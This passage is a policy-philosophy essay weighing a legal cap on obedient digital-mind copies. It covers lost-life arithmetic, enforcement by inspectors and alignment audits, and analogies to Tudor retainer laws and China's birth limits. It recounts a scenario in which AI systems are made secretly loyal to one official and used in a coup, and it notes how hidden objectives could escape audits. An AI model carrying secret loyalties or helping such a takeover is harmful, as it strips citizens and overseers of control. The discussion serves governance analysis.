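All these figures assume the places stay empty, but a cap on loyal copies doesn't require that. The principals could sell their spare hardware to 2,479 further principals, each of whom could run 100 loyal copies. The 2,500 principals would then have 250,000 copies in total, as many as without the cap. If the new copies' lives were as good as the lives the cap prevented, there would be no loss on either the total view or critical-level utilitarianism.

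The principals could also rent the hardware to minds that are loyal to nobody, such as the self-employed copies of Hanson's contract lawyer. On the total view, it doesn't matter whom a mind serves, except where this affects someone's well-being. If an independent mind had 9 units of well-being and a loyal copy had 10, filling the places with independent minds instead of loyal copies would lose 247,900 units, a tenth of the loss from leaving the places empty.

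If well-being consists in getting what one wants, loyal copies with modest and successful principals might instead do very well. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. But engineers could do the same for independent minds, so ease of satisfaction gives no reason to prefer loyal ones.

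The objection from lost lives is therefore much stronger against a limit on all digital minds than against a limit on loyal copies. Opponents of a limit on loyal copies have to show that other minds would not take the spare places. Some places probably would stay empty or go to uses that involve no minds. A principal will often pay more to run a copy that gives her all its earnings than an independent mind could pay in rent, so a cap might make some hardware unprofitable. If a fifth of the places went to weather forecasting and independent minds with equally good lives took the rest, the loss on the total view would be 495,800 units.

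For the same reason, a legislature that counted the lives a cap prevents as a serious loss, but feared large obedient forces, could combine the cap with help for independent minds, such as subsidised hardware. This would not satisfy a principal who wanted the workforce for herself, but her complaint would again be about her own interests.

### Whether identical copies add anything

So far, the calculation has treated 10,000 copies of one mind like 10,000 different people. But the ten-thousandth copy of a contract lawyer might not add as much value as the first.

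One version of this doubt is that identical minds might share a single experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification). If Unification were true, running a happy mind a second time in exactly the same way would add no happiness, so a cap that prevented the second run would cause no loss.

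Bostrom gives several arguments for Duplication. If Unification were true, someone who copied a brain in agony would cause no additional pain, which is hard to believe. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent pain, since every painful experience already exists. It would also make a person's consciousness depend on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

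The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a thought experiment in which surgeons swap two identical brains piece by piece until each has moved to the other end of the operating table. Neither person seems to move at any point, so Zuboff concluded that each must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that, whatever this implies about personal identity, there are two streams of experience throughout, one at each end.

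Bostrom explores when one mind becomes two by imagining a computer that runs a conscious program and splitting each of its wires lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, because current could still cross it if something blocked one half. Once an insulator separates the halves, each could respond to different inputs on its own. Bostrom thinks this independence creates a second stream of experience, and that moving the halves apart afterwards adds nothing. Loyal copies on separate computers are independent in this sense. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly say that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one.

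Unification would make little difference to most loyal copies, because their experiences diverge as soon as one checks a bakery's invoice and another checks a garage's. Only copies that received exactly the same inputs would stay identical, as they might if a principal ran the same mind on three machines in case one failed.

Whether the copies are different people matters a great deal to a person-affecting view, though Bostrom sets the question aside because one person might have two experiences at once. If all 10,000 copies would be a single person continued, that person will exist under the cap too, because the cap allows 100 copies. The other 9,900 would have given her more life, so the cap would be worse for someone who will exist. A person-affecting view could then count the loss of 2,479,000 units, which it excluded when the copies were different people. Critical-level utilitarianism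 would also count the full loss, because it subtracts the critical level only once for each person.

One person probably would not benefit from 10,000 simultaneous lives as much as 10,000 people would benefit from one each. No copy would remember or enjoy what the others were doing, and after a few hundred simultaneous working days, another might add little to her life as a whole. She could also make up the time lost to the cap by running her 100 permitted copies a hundred times faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such gains in speed should matter on person-affecting views, since they benefit minds that already exist.

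### Minds that would benefit more than humans

If well-being is what matters, a developer could do much better than copying a contract lawyer. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had earlier imagined a similar "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

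Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways to make super-beneficiaries. Digital minds might need few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Their speed could also give them far more experience in each calendar year. Engineers could remove boredom and the other mechanisms that make human pleasures fade.

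More speculatively, digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had more use for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. A designed mind need not have this imbalance.

If each of the 247,900 missing lives were worth 1,000 units instead of 10, the loss on the total view would rise from about 2.5 million units to nearly 248 million. This argument would count equally against a cap of 100, 10,000 or a million, and against using electricity for humans when it could run happier minds. Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would tell us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

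Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. Humans could keep everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the third option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that even a tiny share would be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that people with different moral views should prefer this compromise to a gamble on either extreme.

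A total utilitarian who accepted that bargain could also accept a cap on loyal copies. The cap would protect humans from large private forces, and the remaining hardware could support independent minds with excellent lives. She would object if the cap left most available resources unused, but she would have no reason to insist that the happiest minds obey a few principals.

On other views, it matters whether a cap is set before or after the minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications about people who might never exist no longer apply. These beings' needs count like anyone else's, and their claims to scarce resources could be much stronger than ours. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used a similar point to argue that humans have a reason not to create such beings. On a person-affecting view, a legislature that wants a limit should set it before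 the minds exist, when it takes nothing from them.

### Lost lives against lives under a tyranny

Supporters of a cap think it would make a takeover less likely. If they are right, a legislature that counts the lives of copies that are never made should also count the lives a tyranny would make worse. Suppose a principal with a large enough force could seize a country of 10 million people, and her rule would lower each person's well-being by 5 units. The total harm would be 50 million units.

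If the places stay empty and each missing life would be worth 10 units, the loss on the total view is 2,479,000 units. The cap is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a takeover by at least five percentage points. With a critical level of 4, three percentage points are enough. If other minds fill the places, or if missing lives don't count, any reduction is enough, setting aside the cap's losses to the principals and their customers.

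Nobody knows whether a cap would reduce the danger by five percentage points, or at all. If a principal could evade the cap by running her copies faster or using proxies, it might reduce the danger very little. The reduction required on the total view also depends on the size of the country. With 100 million citizens, it would be only half a percentage point.

A legislature unsure which view is right could give each some weight. If it gave the total view a 10% chance of being correct and a strict person-affecting view 90%, the expected loss would be 247,900 units, and the cap would need to reduce the danger by about half a percentage point. But this assumes that units are comparable across the two views, which is controversial. Shulman and Bostrom warn that under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, the theory with the largest stakes would determine the decision even if it is unlikely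 to be true. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans.

The total view can also have disturbing implications about tyrants. A ruler who lowered the welfare of 10 million people by 5 units each could make up for it by running 5 million contented copies with 10 units each, or only 50,000 super-beneficiaries with 1,000 units each. People who find this absurd have a reason to doubt that new happy lives can compensate for harm to existing people, and the objection from lost lives depends on a similar trade. A total utilitarian could reply that the ruler should have made the happy minds without oppressing anyone, and that she could just as easily fill her computers with suffering ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could imprison or mistreat digital minds inside a computer without anyone else noticing.

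Strict person-affecting views have the opposite problem. Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled tyranny could last indefinitely, so most of its victims might not be born yet. But a tyranny would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed in a free country. If their lives were still worth living, then on a strict view the takeover would not count as worse for them. A legislature that ignored unmade copies because it held a strict view would also have to ignore most of the people it wanted to protect.

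Frick and Pummer both try to avoid this result while denying that we must create happy people. On their theories, we can have a reason to create better-off people rather than different, worse-off people. If either theory succeeds, a legislature could give full weight to later generations under a tyranny without giving any to copies that are never made.

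## Whether enforcing a cap would concentrate power

A cap needs an enforcer powerful enough to find and stop a principal who has thousands of obedient copies. Opponents can therefore object that a cap meant to prevent a takeover would give its enforcer the means to carry one out. This objection doesn't depend on owners' rights or on the value of lives that never begin, so even people who would welcome the disbanding of every private force have a reason to worry about the force the enforcer would keep.

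### What an enforcer would have to do

Whoever enforced a cap would have to know what is running on other people's computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs this ability anyway. They argue that it must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, which includes monitoring private computers. In their view, digital minds may need something like child protective services, and pirating software that is also a mind could amount to kidnapping. If most workers were digital, minimum wage and safety laws would have to apply inside computers too. A country that monitored computers for these reasons could use the same system to enforce a cap, but any other country would have to build one.

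The number of computers an enforcer has to watch depends on how efficiently copies run. Davidson and colleagues use a range of estimates for the brain's computing power, under which a principal who breaks a cap of 100 copies might need anywhere from two H100 chips to more than 12,500. The larger number would fill a data centre and use as much electricity as a small town, so an enforcer could find her by watching large buildings. But she could hide two chips in a cupboard, so the enforcer would have to watch almost everyone to find them.

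A higher cap would reduce the need for surveillance. Even a principal with the most efficient copies would need more than 125 chips to exceed a cap of 10,000. A legislature that chooses a low cap to weaken principals may therefore have to create a more intrusive enforcer.

The cap covers only copies that put a principal's aims first, so an enforcer would have to determine each copy's aims as well as count the copies. That would take something like the "alignment audits" that Davidson and colleagues recommend, which search an AI system for hidden objectives. They want auditors to examine a system's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it and that code's change history. They warn that an audit may still fail if the developer has much better AI than the auditor. A capable enforcer would therefore need access to many companies' most valuable secrets, and AI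 about as good as their best.

Judging loyalty would also give officials a lot of discretion. An official who disliked a newspaper could decide that its digital copies were loyal to the owner, while accepting a government supporter's claim that his own copies were independent. Either decision might be hard to prove wrong.

Finally, the enforcer has to be able to stop violators. An accountant running too many copies to process invoices would probably comply after a warning letter, but a principal with 10,000 armed copies might not. The enforcer would need either a stronger force or a way to switch off the principal's computers remotely. A remote switch would reduce the need for a large force, but anyone who controlled it, including a hacker, could shut down the computers of a hospital, court or opposition party.

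### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers without exposing private information. It would have full access to the computer and report whether anything criminal was going on. It would then discard its memories of the inspection, which a human inspector could not do. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked.

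They add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Publishing the code also raises a practical problem, because a computer's owner would need proof that the inspector she let in was running the published version.

Even a perfect inspector of this kind would protect people's secrets better than their freedom, because it would report whatever the law counted as a crime. If a government outlawed running copies that criticised the president, the inspector would report those copies and forget everything else.

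Forgetting would also make mistakes harder to challenge. Suppose inspectors check a million computers that comply with the cap and wrongly report one in a thousand. A thousand innocent owners would then face accusations from inspectors that no longer remember the evidence. A court could require each inspector to leave a sealed record of what it saw, which a judge would open only if the owner disputed the report. Requiring a second inspector to confirm each report could also help. If the two inspectors' errors were independent, the second would wrongly confirm only about one of the thousand reports. But a copy of the first inspector would probably repeat all thousand mistakes, so the second would need a different design. Requiring two reports would also let more violators escape. If each inspector independently detects 90% of violators, both will detect only 81%.

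A more serious problem is that a principal could evade the cap by using proxies. An inspector who visits any one of a principal's hundred proxies will find 100 copies, which is lawful. To discover that the proxies all serve the same person, inspectors would have to remember what they saw and compare it. The privacy that makes this proposal attractive therefore conflicts with the most obvious way of detecting proxies.

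### What an exemption would change

The agency in the worked case might ask for an exemption, arguing that it needs its copies to enforce the cap. Before the cap, it runs 50,000 of the 250,000 copies, or 20%. The twenty private principals together run four times as many.

If the cap binds only the private principals, they keep 2,000 copies between them and the agency has 50,000 of the remaining 52,000, or about 96%. Without starting any new copies, the agency goes from being outnumbered four to one to outnumbering everyone else by 25 to one. If the cap binds the agency too, it keeps 100 copies out of 2,100, or about 5%, the same as each private principal.

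A government could also exempt a private principal it liked from the cap. If one of the twenty kept her 10,000 copies while everyone else, including the agency, obeyed the cap, her share of all copies would rise from 4% to 83%. If the government exempted both her and the agency, the other nineteen would have about 3% of the copies between them.

| Who is exempt | Copies running | Agency's share | Largest private share |
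|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 250,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Agency | 52,000 | 96% | 0.2% |
| Nobody | 2,100 | 5% | 5% |
| One private principal | 12,000 | 0.8% | 83% |
| Agency and one private principal | 61,900 | 81% | 16% |

These percentages do not measure power directly. If the private copies only check invoices, they were never much protection against an armed agency. States normally control most of the armed force in a country, and most people prefer this to private armies. But the agency's copies might obey orders that police officers and soldiers could refuse.

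Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. They think exclusive access to such AI is dangerous in itself and also makes the other dangers worse. With it, a head of state could get expert advice on how to fill the army with AI loyal to him, and a company's chief executive could create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. This argument concerns the quality of the AI rather than the number of copies, and the agency might use the same software as everyone else. Exempting the agency from the cap would come closest to the arrangement they fear if the agency also had better AI than the principals it inspected.

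In one of Davidson and colleagues' invented scenarios, the US government combines its most advanced AI work into a single national project under a man named Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these make later systems, including the army's robots, secretly loyal to him. When the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has the robots surround the White House. In this story an official overthrows the government that appointed him, so politicians have their own reasons to be wary of an exemption. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralised projects unless they are necessary to reduce other risks.

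Selective enforcement can have much the same effect as an exemption without appearing in the law. Governments often leave some legal powers unused because they don't have enough staff. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would remove this limit and could let leaders enforce laws selectively against their opponents. An agency with 50,000 copies could examine every computer its critics owned and ignore those of its friends.

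### How English kings limited private retinues

Late medieval England faced a similar problem. Lords paid men to serve them and gave them livery, a badge or clothing that showed whose men they were. These retainers did ordinary household and estate work, and kings relied on them to fight foreign wars. Some also rioted and intimidated juries. From 1390, Parliament passed laws limiting who could receive livery, and later who could receive fees for service. Lords could generally keep their household servants, estate officials and lawyers. McKelvie (2012), in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism*, found 334 cases brought under these laws between 1390 and about 1520.

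Of these, 148 date from the reign of Henry VII, who took the throne by force in 1485. His act of 1504 set a penalty of 100 shillings (£5) a month for each man a lord illegally retained. It also let the king exempt lords by granting them a licence to retain men.

George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, faced charges in 1507 of illegally retaining 471 men. His fine came to more than £70,650, the penalty for 471 men at £5 per man per month for 30 months. It was more than all his English estates were worth. McKelvie explains that nobody expected him to pay it in full. The debt put him at Henry VII's mercy, and he could not enter Kent, Surrey, Sussex or Hampshire without royal permission. James Stanley, the bishop of Ely, received an even larger fine of £145,610. But a surviving licence allowed Sir Thomas Lovell, one of Henry's ministers, to retain 1,365 men, nearly three times as many as Bergavenny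 was accused of retaining.

McKelvie concludes that Henry VII used the laws tactically to weaken people he distrusted. Earlier kings had also shown favour in enforcing them. Edward IV stopped the proceedings against the dukes of Norfolk and Suffolk in 1471, after they had helped him recover the throne. In 1469 he had suspended the case against the earl of Shrewsbury only until he chose to resume it, which gave the earl a good reason to behave. Henry VII halted a case against eleven Londoners from Southwark, including brewers and tailors, because they had paid their fines directly into his coffers.

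This history partly supports the objection, because the king could still decide whom to ruin and whom to license, even though the rule was public and the penalty precise. A severe penalty helped him, because the more a lord owed, the more the king could demand in return for not collecting it.

This history doesn't show that limits on private forces must lead to tyranny. Retainers had caused violence, and McKelvie thinks some prosecutions were genuine attempts to restore order. Henry VIII cancelled the rest of Bergavenny's fine and restored him to the royal council, but seven years into his reign Bergavenny was again facing charges, this time for retaining 85 men. The kings also didn't get rid of private retinues. In *Licenses to retain in Tudor England, 1541–1585*, McKelvie (2024) calls it a myth that Henry VII wanted to end noble retaining. Later Tudor monarchs continued to license selected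 people to keep retainers.

The comparison with copies fails in several ways. English law limited the kinds of men a lord could retain, and did not set one maximum number for every lord. The king also had to rely on local justices and juries, and many people ignored the charges against them. A government with digital inspectors might catch almost everyone it chose to pursue.

An exempt agency with 50,000 loyal copies would also be more worrying than a Tudor king because it would need less help from others. Henry VII had no large standing army and needed the nobles' men in wartime, so he could not disarm all the nobles at once or risk making enemies of them all.

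### Fines and local enforcement in China

From 1980 until the end of 2015, China limited many couples to one child. In much of the countryside, couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and many ethnic minorities had higher limits.

Couples who broke the rules usually owed a fine, which provinces set as a multiple of local incomes and often increased for richer families. In 2014, the film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan (about $1.2 million) for having three children. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy after she could not pay 40,000 yuan. The forced abortion was illegal even under Chinese law, but local officials' careers depended partly on meeting birth targets.

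A fine for each extra copy could create the same inequality. Suppose the fine is $10,000 a year. A principal whose copies each earn $5,000 a year will obey the cap, while one whose copies each earn $50,000 will pay the fine and keep $40,000 on each extra copy. The cap would then restrain only the poorer principal. A principal who expected to seize the country would hardly care about the fine.

Fines can also distort the enforcer's incentives. Local governments in China kept much of the money they collected for extra births, so they had a reason to tolerate violations as long as people paid. An agency funded by fines on extra copies might likewise prefer that rich principals exceed the cap and pay the fine.

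The Chinese case also shows how enforcers can treat their critics. In 2005, Chen Guangcheng, a self-taught lawyer, documented forced abortions and sterilisations around the city of Linyi. The next year, a court sentenced him to more than four years in prison, officially for damaging property and disrupting traffic. Rules restraining the family planning officials would not have helped him much, because other officials punished him under other laws.

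Some of the penalties fell on the children. Many whose parents had broken the rules had trouble getting the household registration they needed for school and medical care. If extra copies are persons, a law that denied them legal protection because their principal had exceeded a cap would also wrongly punish them for someone else's violation.

But birth limits are a poor model of how enforcement could lead to a takeover. They were meant to slow population growth, and a director with three children has no more power over his neighbours than with one. When rich families paid to exceed the limit, the result was unfair but didn't endanger anyone. A principal who paid to keep 10,000 armed copies would defeat the purpose of the cap. The state also had no children of its own to exempt, so nothing in this history corresponds to the agency's 96%. The history does show that a numerical limit can fall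 hardest on people without money or connections, even when the law applies to nearly everyone.

### Controlling the enforcer

On Pettit's theory, a cap would not make people free if it replaced their dependence on private principals with dependence on an agency the public could not control in practice. If the agency had 50,000 armed copies and everyone else had 2,000 between them, it is unclear who could make the agency obey a court.

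The most direct answer is to apply the cap to the state as well. Inspecting computers doesn't require loyal copies, which answers the agency's objection that it could not then enforce the law. An AI inspector built to follow a published rule, even against its employer's wishes, doesn't put any principal's aims first, so it would not count toward the cap. Even 100 loyal copies, working around the clock, could make 876,000 one-hour inspections a year.

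Doing without an exemption for armed forces is harder. If the state needs 50,000 armed copies, it could divide them among five commands of 10,000. Each command would have about 19% of the 52,000 copies then running, and none could overpower the other four by numbers alone. The division would achieve nothing if all five commanders took orders from the same president and could not refuse. The inspectors should also belong to a separate body, so that the people who decide who has broken the law don't command the force that punishes offenders.

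After Henry IV deposed Richard II in 1399, Parliament restricted even the king's own retinue, because Richard's men had attacked and robbed his subjects. Knights and esquires could wear the king's badge only in his presence. Parliament loosened this rule within two years, and McKelvie found no prosecutions for illegal livery from that time. A cap on the enforcing agency's own copies would likewise mean little unless somebody outside the agency could count them and bring a case.

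Public criteria are useful too, but the act of 1504 shows that publishing the penalty isn't enough. The law should also govern whom the agency investigates, for example by having it choose principals by public lottery. If the agency inspected a tenth of them each year, the chance of the same critic being chosen five years in a row would be one in 100,000, so if that happened, her lawyers would have good evidence of cheating. The agency should also have to publish its reasons when it finds a violation and decides not to act, because favouritism is harder to see than harassment.

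Courts would have to be independent enough to continue a case when the government wanted it dropped. Edward IV and Henry VII stopped prosecutions by writing to their judges. An act of 1406 had let private citizens sue on the king's behalf and keep half the fine if they won. A modern version might let citizens sue a favoured principal, or the agency itself, for exceeding the cap. They would need access to the inspectors' findings, and courts would have to prevent rich principals from using the lawsuits to harass competitors.

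Several inspectors would protect the public best if different people chose them. The government, the opposition and the courts could each appoint one, and all three could examine the agency's computers as well as private ones. Davidson and colleagues similarly want legislatures to have their own technical experts. They also argue that safeguards last longer when several powerful groups would lose something if a leader removed those safeguards. An opposition party with its own inspector would notice at once if the government locked that inspector out.

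Expiry dates make a government ask for permission again, but they often fail. The act of 1504 was supposed to last only for Henry VII's lifetime, yet prosecutions for illegal livery continued under his son. In a public letter in 1980, the Chinese Communist Party suggested that a different population policy might be possible in thirty years, but the one-child limit lasted for thirty-five.

Digital enforcers could make outdated rules even harder to end. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make some institutions extremely stable, because exact copies of a committed mind could enforce the same rules indefinitely, whether those rules protect minorities or keep a tyrant in power. They advise against making too many permanent choices early.

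A legislature could reduce this danger by making the exemption expire before the cap. If the legislature did not renew the exemption after two years, for example, the agency would have to cut its copies to 100 while the private limits stayed in force. If the cap expired first, the agency would keep its enormous lead until its rivals had rebuilt their forces. But someone would still have to make an unwilling agency comply, so this safeguard depends on the divided command and outside inspectors.

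These measures would reduce the danger, but they would also let more people see inside private computers. A principal may reasonably feel less free with three inspectors than with one. Montana's right-to-compute law would also require the state to justify monitoring on this scale. The safeguards are easiest to accept for armed copies, where the danger is greatest and fewer people would need inspecting, and hardest for a general cap of 100.

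### If rival states ignore the cap

A country that controls its enforcer well might still worry about foreign governments that have no cap. Suppose a rival state has 250,000 loyal copies, as many as this country had before its cap. The rival now has 119 times as many copies if the cap binds the agency, but about five times as many if the agency is exempt. Rivalry between states is therefore a strong reason for an exemption, even though the exemption concentrates power at home.

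These totals overstate the immediate military loss. A cap on private principals removes none of the agency's 50,000 copies, and private copies that check invoices have no military role. The economic loss could matter more. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may be more likely to race to grow their economies until one has overwhelming military superiority than to start a destructive war at once. The winner could then coerce the others with few losses. If a capped economy grew by 3% a year and a rival of the same size grew by 10%, the rival's economy would be 3.7 times as large after twenty years. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a cap on loyal copies still allows independent minds to work.

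English kings faced a version of this problem. McKelvie found no livery cases for several years before Edward IV invaded France in 1475, and suggests, on evidence he admits is thin, that the king quietly stopped enforcing the law because he needed the nobles to raise troops. In Ireland, where defence was a more pressing concern, the parliament of 1494–5 let lords keep retainers if they registered the men and answered for their conduct. A legislature that feared an armed rival could similarly let weapons companies exceed the cap if they registered every copy and accepted liability for what the copies did.

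Countries sometimes accept limits that their rivals reject. More than 160 joined a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, Russia and China did not. But in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed their view of the risk, five countries that border Russia decided to leave. Legislators who adopt a cap alone should expect similar pressure to abandon it in a crisis.

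Whether such a cap is defensible depends partly on what it is meant to prevent. A principal who could seize the country is dangerous to her fellow citizens whatever foreign governments do, and giving her more copies might not make the country safer from invasion. If domestic takeover and foreign conquest were equally bad, a cap that reduced the chance of takeover by three percentage points would make people safer if it raised the chance of conquest by two points, but less safe if it raised it by five. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, but a limit on private armed copies is much more likely to make people safer than a limit that also covers the army and most of the economy.

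A cap that only one country adopts may benefit other countries too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress could make the leading country in AI so dominant over the rest that whoever took control of that country might go on to control the world. People in other countries therefore have an interest in whether the leading country restrains its own principals and officials, even if their own governments have no cap.

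A principal could also move her copies abroad and direct them from home. The law could count every copy that a resident commands, wherever it runs, but inspectors would have no right to enter a foreign data centre. Bostrom and Shulman note that groups of selfless agents spread across several countries might survive anything one state did to them. This is a serious weakness in a national cap on copies that do office work, because they can do it from anywhere. It matters less for armed robots, which have to cross the border to threaten anyone on the other side.

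An international cap would solve some of these problems if governments could verify that others were obeying it. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The two sides might build one together in a way both could understand, but if one side were less skilled, it might miss a flaw the other had hidden. To avoid this, the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it, though this would work only if the less skilled side could build a good enough system.

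Until governments have inspectors they all trust, a legislature could adopt the cap in stages. It could limit private armed copies immediately, since a country rarely relies on private armies for its defence. It could make any broader limit take effect only when the country's main rivals accept the same limit and the accompanying inspections.
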